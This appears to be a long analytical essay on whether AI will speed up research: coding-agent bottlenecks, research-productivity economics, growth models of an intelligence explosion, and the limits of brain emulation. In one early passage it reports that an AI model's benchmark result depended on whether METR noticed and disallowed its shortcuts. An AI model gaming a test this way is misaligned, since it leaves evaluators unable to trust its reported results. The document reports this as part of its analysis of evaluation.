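Brooks's reasoning about accidental difficulty helps explain why so much extra code produced so few extra releases. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of the time a release takes, and deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it take the other 60 per cent. If agents make the writing ten times faster, the total time falls by 36 per cent, and the team works about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

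The same calculation can be done in reverse with the figures from Demirer, Musolff and Yang. If developers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and released software 1.3 times as often, writing would have accounted for about 36 per cent of the time per release. This is only an illustration, because activity is not the same as writing speed and the releases may have become larger. But it shows that the two results are compatible, since agents could be as productive as the activity figures suggest and still leave most of the delay in place.

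For now, the bottleneck has mostly moved from writing code to specifying and checking it. The Bun port went quickly because its specification and tests already existed. SWE-bench Verified became unreliable because its specifications and tests were inadequate, and GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on whether METR noticed and disallowed its shortcuts. Faster code-writing makes this checking more valuable, because a team that relies on automatic tests will accept any program that passes them in the wrong way.

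Specification, review and testing need not remain human work either. Agents already write tests and review code, and the Bun port could hardly have been finished in 11 days if people had read every line. METR's results on judgement are a single measurement of late-2026 models, so they don't show a trend. A ceiling set by human attention could keep rising as agents do more of the checking, provided they make different mistakes from the agents that wrote the code.

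Trained networks now write varied, working programs, so Lanier was wrong in 2000 about what learning could do. He also doubted that computers would become virtuoso engineers by about 2050. Agents are already semi-autonomous, but it is too early to tell whether he was right. His 2002 statement about software "as we know it" holds only in a narrower form. The code is still of the kind he described, but human engineers' ability to analyse it no longer limits how fast people can produce it.

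For the heart and lung simulations, coding agents remove one of Lanier's reasons for expecting thinking to stop. If the lung team finds that the shape of the pressure wave matters, agents could revise both simulations and everything built on them at a cost the teams might accept. But the teams have no earlier program that defines how the joined organs should behave, whereas the Bun port had the original Bun. They would have to base their tests on patient measurements, and writing code faster does not produce those any sooner.

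## Estimating whether research gets harder faster than tools improve

How much computers can speed up the kind of research the heart and lung teams need depends on how fast discoveries get harder as a field advances and how much of the work software can do. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the difficulty rises too fast.

### The complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

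Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast that a "singularity", the point at which machines far outstrip human intelligence, would arrive in about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires people to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these by 2045. They thought that neuroscience advances irregularly, and that whenever researchers understand one level of the brain they find a more complicated level beneath it. They wrote, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They called this the complexity brake and thought it slowed AI research too.

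In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his later book. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reproduces much of the exchange. Allen and Greaves had written that laws of accelerating progress "will work until they don't". Kurzweil answered with his argument that technologies succeed one another and with a comparison to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, yet a gas as a whole behaves very regularly, and he thought unpredictable research projects add up to a smooth trend in the same way. The comparison is weak on the point in dispute because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, leaving the harder ones for later, whereas a molecule does not become harder to move because others have already moved.

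Kurzweil also repeated his argument that the genome's tens of millions of bytes of design information must account for the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so most of these connections must follow repeated patterns. The genome's size limits how long the description can be, but not how hard it is to find, just as a twelve-character password is short but can take a computer centuries to guess.

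His stronger point was that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain works. The same was true of later language models, so the complexity brake applies less strongly to the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, building from scratch. Their deadline of 2045 is still far off. AI Impacts concluded that nobody could judge the argument without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, because descriptions like "slow" and "far to go" are not enough to estimate a date.

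### How economists measure research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of some result, such as the density of computer chips, divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

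"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by almost 7 per cent a year. The paper also reports falling research productivity in crop yields, medicine and most of the companies examined. For the US economy, it estimates that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

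The method has several weak points:

- The unit. A percentage gain need not be the right measure of an idea. Engineers in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip each year than engineers in 1971, so by an absolute count each researcher achieved vastly more. Bloom and colleagues used percentages because older theories of growth predicted that a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth, and their data contradict those theories.
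- The match between effort and result. Chip companies also pay researchers to reduce power consumption and improve reliability, which density does not capture, and they draw on university physics that they did not pay for.
- Crowding. If twice as many researchers duplicate some of one another's work, productivity per researcher falls even when the ideas are no harder to find.
- The economy-wide figure. It relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Alexey Guzey and colleagues objected that this also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with new ideas.

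These objections could change the estimated size of the decline in a particular field, but they are less likely to eliminate a decline that appears in so many fields with different measures of output.

Chips improved about three-million-fold over the same 43 years in which research productivity fell 18-fold. That improvement is 21.5 doublings, and each took only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before, since 1.14 multiplied by itself 21.5 times is about 18. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. Research became harder much faster relative to progress in the economy as a whole, where Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of productivity makes further progress between eight and nine times as hard.

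### The growth equation

The same reasoning works for AI that improves its own software. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, E for the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt for the rate at which A rises. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

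Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much progress increases with more researchers. Doubling their number multiplies progress by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if they get in one another's way. The exponent β, which was about 0.2 for chips, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After software quality doubles, the same research effort produces 1/2^β of the previous growth rate.

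If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, the growth rate rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, because the additional researchers more than offset the increasing difficulty of research, and falls if r is below 1.

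Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research and give an r of about 1.39. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, where a doubling means that developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

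The case in the table with r below 1 changes one assumption by supposing that labour can only partly replace the computing needed for experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that this shrinks the benefit of extra labour to about a third. That lowers λ to 0.47 and r to 0.46.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39 | r = 0.46 |
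|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| Ninth | 2 weeks | 7.6 years |
| All nine together | 17 months | more than 23 years |

After 17 months in the faster case, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the calculation continued, infinitely many more doublings would occur in the following seven weeks. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The equation can therefore describe the start of an acceleration, but it can't be used to predict how far the acceleration goes.

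In the slower case, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so even a strong complexity brake slows progress without capping it.

Even if r is below 1, a burst of rapid progress is possible. Both columns begin at today's pace, but full automation could suddenly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, compared with the thousands companies now employ, if such AI cost no more to run than today's models. If that increase immediately made progress ten times as fast, the nine doublings in the slower case would take 28 months instead of 23 years.

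A value of r above 1 also doesn't guarantee a noticeable explosion. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, but reports of r usually give only their ratio. The economic model *GATE* (2025), which measures effort in dollars, has default values of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β, so r is 1.25 but the difference is only 0.08. Starting from the same 4.5-month doubling time, progress would take more than six years to become ten times as fast, and by then the software would have to be about three trillion times as efficient.

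### Current estimates of r

Most published estimates are slightly above 1, with wide margins of error. *GATE* takes its ratio from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving program. The median estimate for each was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount.

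Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI by comparing improvements in software efficiency with the number of published papers. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) were much less decisive because both included values below it.

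Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's inputs. Since late 2022, the company's spending on computing had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models had roughly tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, those growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Computing takes about two-thirds of research spending, so it gets two-thirds of the weight, which puts the growth rate of total inputs at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. To allow for experiments that need computing, they also divided every estimate by three, which puts all of them well below 1.

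Flaws in their data could bias the estimates of r in different directions. Counting only papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a feature of today's language models inspired by work in computer vision. If research in those neighbouring fields grew more slowly than language research, the true r is higher. Chan and colleagues point out that computing grew rapidly throughout the period and that some software improvements pay off only at large scale, so the estimates may count gains from bigger machines as gains from software. With fixed hardware, r would be lower.

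What counts as software quality is also uncertain. The estimates mostly concern the computing needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing needed to run the model. A more capable model may be worth more than many copies of a weaker one. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would have little impact on the world.

Even the starting pace is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every nine months, rather than every 4.5 months as Chan and colleagues assume. The slower pace would stretch their 17 months to nearly three years.

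### Bottlenecks and weak links

The growth equation treats research as one activity, but researchers have to think of ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. If software speeds up only some of this, Brooks's calculation about accidental difficulties applies. Its general form is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who set out the reasoning in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

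1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI made 80 per cent of the work instantaneous, a project that took 100 days would still take 20, so it would be at most five times as fast. Automating 99 per cent would raise the maximum to 100 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the share of work that isn't automated limits the speedup, so the limit rises as automation spreads.

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has studied similar effects in whole economies. Producing something useful usually takes many complementary tasks, and doing more of one cannot make up for doing too little of another. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. He and Christopher Tonetti concluded that automation would accelerate economic growth, but slowly, because output would increasingly depend on the tasks that people still did.

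The strength of a weak link depends on how well one input can stand in for another. Economists describe this with a number ρ. Suppose that research uses labour and computing with equal weight, that computing stays fixed and that AI labour becomes unlimited:

| Value of ρ | How well labour replaces computing | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Poorly, as in Amdahl's law with half the work automated | 2 times |
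| −0.2 | Moderately | 32 times |
| 0 | Well enough that labour alone can always add more | No maximum |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets ρ to −0.2 and gets a maximum of about 30. An argument about bottlenecks can therefore support almost any conclusion until someone measures ρ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could replace computing fairly easily in a model that considers only the total amount of computing for research, but hardly at all in a model where experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. If the second model is right, software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion. Researchers can extrapolate from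 small experiments to large ones, but nobody knows how reliably they could do so over a long series of improvements.

Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. Large training runs can last three months or more, but the ninth doubling in the case above 1 takes two weeks. To keep that pace, developers would have to improve a model after its main training or learn to train equally good models much faster. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but do not know how much either would help.

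Hardware could loosen some of these constraints over a longer period. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which progress in one area helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to runaway growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation spread fast enough. As with Amdahl's law, the result depends on the unautomated share, and the researchers had to assume how quickly it would shrink.

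### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one version, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the world's population to a curve of the same kind that became infinite in 2026.

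His main argument compares research to fishing, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He stresses that the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, not from who works on them, so replacing human researchers with AI will not remove it. He cites the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity as an example, and adds that physical limits eventually block any approach engineers take. He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process.

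The growth equation already includes the fishing problem, as β. Thorstad is right that AI researchers cannot eliminate β, but an explosion requires only that their number or ability grow faster than the difficulty of research. In a footnote, he says that diminishing research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI will supply. When both are considered, his example counts against his argument, because a workforce that doubled with every doubling in chip density would easily have overcome an extra difficulty of 14 per cent.

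Thorstad's other main argument is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings, protein prediction and weather forecasting. Whether a gain looks linear can depend on the scale. In chess's Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared a year later, is one, although Fithian's analysis casts doubt on its scale. Much of this argument therefore depends on the choice of scale, and neither side has shown that its scale measures the ability to do research.

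His demand for evidence of sustained growth has held up better. Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient. The estimates of r come from a period when the numbers of researchers and computers were both growing, and nobody has observed what happens when the number of computers stays fixed. Chan and colleagues defend a smaller claim than the one he attacks. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less. That could happen and then fade long before AI was "a thousand times more intelligent" than a person, a phrase that may not have a clear meaning.

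### Evidence from AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough AI research for people to look for the feedback directly. Most of the figures come from companies with a financial interest in them. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI and Anthropic, report Anthropic's statement that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026. Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its research and development that its own models rate as completed by AI with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

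Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Amdahl's law may explain this. If 26 per cent of the work became instantaneous and nothing else changed, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require making half the work instantaneous. The comparison is rough because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, and the index may not correspond to working time. Still, one would expect automation to rise rapidly and research speed to rise modestly at this stage, whether or not an explosion follows.

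OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. GPT-6, the company's latest model, also failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff could complete. In an essay that month, Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement, though here too staff may have been giving better models harder work.

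Outside tests of whole research projects are rare. An automated system produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards. Later, in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two case studies cannot establish a success rate, but they suggest that the agents were worse at judging what a result means than at programming. This fits METR's finding that models designed no useful tests of AI systems.

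Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to compare the feedback with the threshold. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. The direct part of that effect is usually less than 1 per cent because ideas get harder to find. The rest comes through better AI, which helps to find the next improvement. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their figures, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for acceleration to sustain itself. The actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9 per cent.

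Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a factor of 2.4, but the threshold requires a factor of 4, so the feedback was substantial but too weak to sustain an acceleration without more people or computing. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the feedback is getting stronger. The 9 per cent rests on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which can be wrong, as METR's trial of developers in early 2025 showed. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

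AI companies could narrow this uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much the budget affects what they discover. The clearest evidence that r is above 1 would be software efficiency doubling in less and less time while a company's staff and computers stayed the same. If the doubling time lengthened under those conditions as AI took over the research, research would be getting harder faster than the tools were improving.

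Either result would apply to AI research, where a computer can run most of the experiments. Allen and Greaves drew their main example from neuroscience, where someone must also obtain and measure tissue.

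## Testing claims about modelling the brain and human behaviour

Allen and Greaves took slow progress in neuroscience as a reason to expect slow progress in AI. That follows only if a machine has to work like a brain in order to do what people do. Someone who sets out to model a mind may have any of three targets:

- Capability: matching what people can do, such as writing a program or following a conversation. The machine can use any method.
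- Prediction: forecasting what people will do, including their mistakes. A calculator is better than people at arithmetic, but it cannot predict which sums they will get wrong.
- Mechanism: reproducing how a brain produces behaviour, so that silencing a group of neurons has the same effect in the model as in the animal. The most ambitious version is whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from its measured structure.

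*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory or report that it was missing. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, language models are brain simulators in a sense, because they replicate some human behaviour, but they process information differently from brains. A limit on emulating the brain therefore need not limit how well software can imitate behaviour, or vice versa.

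### Cherniak's unverifiable program

In 1988 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, estimated the size of a program that would represent a whole human mind. He allowed 100,000 entries each for words and concepts, for general facts and for goals, and 600,000 patterns for perception and movement. Personal memories make up most of the rest. A 70-year life has about 36 million minutes. If people sleep for a third of them, store one memory in each waking minute and forget nine-tenths of those memories, they keep about 2.4 million. The total is around 3 million items, though Cherniak thought it could be as high as 10 million.

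If each item took 100 statements of code, 10 million items would need a billion statements. The studies he cited found about one bug per 100 statements even after proper testing, which would leave 10 million bugs. Size alone does not make a program unmanageable, as Linux has shown, so his argument also depends on how the program is organised:

- Beliefs affect one another. A change in one can alter many others, so modules cannot confine faults as they do in an operating system.
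- The mind is probably a patchwork of special-purpose rules. A few general principles would make it easier to check.
- People rely on shortcuts because exact methods cost too much. Checking 140 independent beliefs for consistency by trying every combination means testing 2¹⁴⁰ cases, or about 10⁴². A computer that tested one case in the time light takes to cross a proton could not have finished since the big bang.

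A program that relies on shortcuts is hard to verify because the shortcuts only have to work often enough in the situations that matter, and nobody can list those situations. Cherniak concluded that even if researchers had the correct program for the human mind, they might not be able to show that it was correct.

This conclusion has held up. Cherniak noted that formal proofs of correctness had covered only programs of under 500 lines. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. A program of a billion statements would still be more than 100,000 times as long, and a proof also needs an exact specification, which nobody has for a mind.

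However, his argument applies much less to capability than to mechanism. He denied that he had proved such a program impossible to build, and he left open whether a simpler program with a different structure could behave as intelligently as people do. He also quoted Alan Turing's suggestion that engineers might build a working machine by largely experimental methods and be unable to describe how it operates, a description that fits trained neural networks fairly well.

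Cherniak doubted that people could rationally rely on a fully intelligent program as much as on a human taxi driver. Driverless taxis, whose software is far narrower, now carry passengers in several cities. Regulators can compare the taxis' accident rate with that of human drivers, even though the makers have not proved the software correct.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a much stronger claim. They hold that mathematics rules out human-level AI permanently, whatever software anyone invents, and that machines will not even reach the general cognitive performance of a crow. In simplified form, they argue:

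1. Human-level AI needs technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

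In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists the seven features that make a system complex in the book's sense. The system's parts and boundaries change, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and all four fundamental physical forces are involved. Averages over its possible states do not predict its path, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and its behaviour depends on context. It is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

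Chaos severely limits prediction. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Halving the errors in the starting measurements then extends the useful forecast by two days. Extending it by 20 days requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate, which a faster computer cannot provide.

Simon points out that this limits copies of a particular system more than new examples of the same type. Meteorologists cannot forecast weeks ahead which square mile a hurricane will strike, but they can build models that produce realistic hurricanes. Similarly, an exact and lasting copy of one person's brain may be unachievable even if a machine with human-level intelligence is achievable. Simon adds that digital systems, such as a neural network during training, can have many of the seven features themselves.

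In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith extend their claim to the climate, arguing that models can never fully capture it. That may be true, but incomplete models have been useful. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found that 10 of 17 global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 were consistent with what happened. The number rose to 14 after they allowed for differences between assumed and actual influences on the climate, such as emissions.

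Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that current mathematics cannot model complex systems perfectly. To show that no future mathematics could, they would need a proof like Turing's, which shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Instead, they examine existing methods and cite physicists such as Richard Feynman, who thought the necessary advance would never come. Rapaport also doubts that a perfect model is necessary, because people get by with incomplete models of the world.

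Simon builds on this last point, arguing that if rough models are good enough for people to cope with storms and stock market crashes, they should be good enough for a machine. If they are not good enough, people do not cope either, and a machine can match people without coping. Saba adds in *AI without Fear* that people already run programs whose behaviour no known mathematics can model, so being unable to model something does not prevent anyone from building it.

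The argument depends most on its second premise, because without it a limit on emulating brains does not limit AI. Rapaport replies that most AI researchers want a machine that gets similar results and do not care whether it works like a brain. Landgrebe and Smith say they consider and reject such alternatives. Systems that write programs without emulating a brain make it harder to accept that emulation is the only way, but they do not refute Landgrebe and Smith, because none clearly matches people's general abilities. The second edition keeps the core argument, according to its description on PhilPeople. Landgrebe and Smith's claim about crows would be the easiest part to refute, if both sides agreed beforehand on a test of what crows can do.

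### What 23 million bytes of genome can show

Kurzweil argued that a modest genome means a modest brain design. He put the human genome at 800 million bytes. Removing redundancies, such as sequences that repeat hundreds of thousands of times, reduced his figure to 23 million bytes, which he remarked was less than Microsoft Word.

The larger figure is easy to check. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four letters and so takes two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes. The smaller figure depends on a judgement about which parts of the genome matter, but other methods give similar results. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8 per cent of the genome, or about 60 million bytes. Cherniak allowed 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages for the genes that specify the brain, or roughly 20 to 60 million bytes.

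These figures limit how many independent details of a brain's design people can inherit through their DNA. They are good evidence against the view that evolution built billions of separate rules into the brain, but they do not limit the information in an adult brain. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a simple list of where 100 trillion connections lead would fill about 450 trillion bytes, 20 million times Kurzweil's figure. As he recognised, the genome specifies processes, and chance and experience help determine the connections. Emulating a particular adult's brain therefore requires measuring the connections that formed.

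A short set of instructions can also be hard to interpret. The code that trains a language model may be only a few thousand lines long, while the weights it produces take up hundreds of billions of bytes. An engineer can understand every line of that code without knowing what the model will learn. The genome is harder to interpret because its effects depend on the chemistry of the cell. To run it as a program, a computer would have to calculate how proteins fold, move and react with one another as a body grows.

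The entire genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 100 million base pairs, or 25 million bytes, which is almost exactly Kurzweil's figure for the useful part of the human genome. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviours, but nobody has shown that one reproduces its whole nervous system. A small genome is therefore weak evidence that an accurate brain model will arrive soon.

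### Maps of connections and models built on them

A connectome is a map of a brain's connections. To make one, researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in 1986 |
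| Female fruit fly, brain | About 139,000 | All, in 2024 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | More than 166,000 | All, released in 2026 |
| Mouse, brain | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, in 2025 |
| Human, brain | About 86 billion | A fragment of about a cubic millimetre, in 2024 |

The FlyWire project's 2024 fly map includes about 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. That year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical the first neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. When the researchers activated the neurons that sense sugar or water, the model predicted which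 other neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding.

Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the model predicts motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. The passage it quotes from Shiu's paper makes a narrower claim about feeding circuits. The narrower result is still impressive, because the model treats nearly all neurons as alike and takes most of its detail from the map of the fly's brain.

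In 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly brain to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had published the brain model, which came from Shiu's work, but not the new part connecting it to the body. Eon also planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although nobody has a complete map of one.

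Realistic walking is poor evidence that a simulated animal has a realistic brain. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a virtual animal that Tuthill and three colleagues built by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body. The worm network received signals from the body, and a second, artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the worm network's motor signals into leg movements. The animal walked much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the trained network must have produced the walking. Anyone who claims to have emulated a fly could run the same check by substituting a wrong or scrambled connectome and seeing whether the behaviour continues.

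The male fly map led to a wave of demonstrations in September 2026. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain, So Engineers Taught It To Play* (Leong, 2026) described fly networks steering characters in Doom and Super Mario 64. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The network that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained too heavily on a single track and made little use of its visual input.

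### What the maps leave out

Researchers in the MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched videos, then mapped the surrounding cubic millimetre of the same mouse's brain. This tissue, about a five-hundredth of the brain, held more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. When the results appeared in 2025, people had fully corrected the tracing of only some of the neurons.

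The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports a resting-state simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation shows that computers can handle a model of that size, but not that the model's activity matches a mouse's. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025) places mouse and human emulation at the proof-of-concept stage.

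Data are scarcer than computing power. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Calcium imaging, which detects the rise in calcium when neurons fire, covers nearly all of a zebrafish larva's brain and about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it is usually too slow to separate individual spikes. Most connectomes also omit the types of receptor at each synapse and the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Researchers don't yet know which of these details an emulation needs.

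More recording would not fill all the gaps. Suppose that a neuron's response is *ax + by*, where *x* and *y* are signals from two other neurons and *a* and *b* are the strengths of the connections. If those two neurons always fire together, only the sum *a + b* can be worked out from recordings, so strengths of 3 and 1 fit the data as well as 1 and 3. An experimenter can tell these possibilities apart by silencing one of the two neurons, but a brain has a vast number of such combinations. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch neurons on and off, and propose starting with worms, flies and zebrafish larvae.

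### Kurzweil's forecast for 2031

Kurzweil forecast detailed models of the brain's regions within thirty years, a timeline he called conservative. That period ends in July 2031, so it is too early to make a final judgment on the forecast.

He did not define "detailed", and he accepted algorithms that do the same job as a cluster of neurons without copying each one. If any published model of a region counts, he may be right. A stricter test would require a model to predict both activity not used to fit it and the effects of silencing particular neurons. The forecast will almost certainly fail that test. Very few human brain regions have models that come close to passing, and researchers cannot collect the necessary data from healthy people because the methods that resolve single neurons are invasive.

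Progress has also been slower than Kurzweil assumed. He wrote that the speed and bandwidth of human brain scanning were doubling every year, which would multiply them about 130,000 times in 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues used a different measure, the data rate of neural recording, mostly in animals. They estimate that it grew about a hundredfold in the 17 years after 2008, which is one doubling about every two and a half years.

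Mapping has become cheaper too. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, halving roughly every five years. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that it could now take about five years and $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron. His estimate depends on chemically expanding the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, on proteins that give neurons different colours, and on AI that corrects the tracing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. Costs would have to fall a hundredfold in five years, far faster than in the past, so a finished mouse map will be better evidence than the projection.

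### Predicting people without modelling their brains

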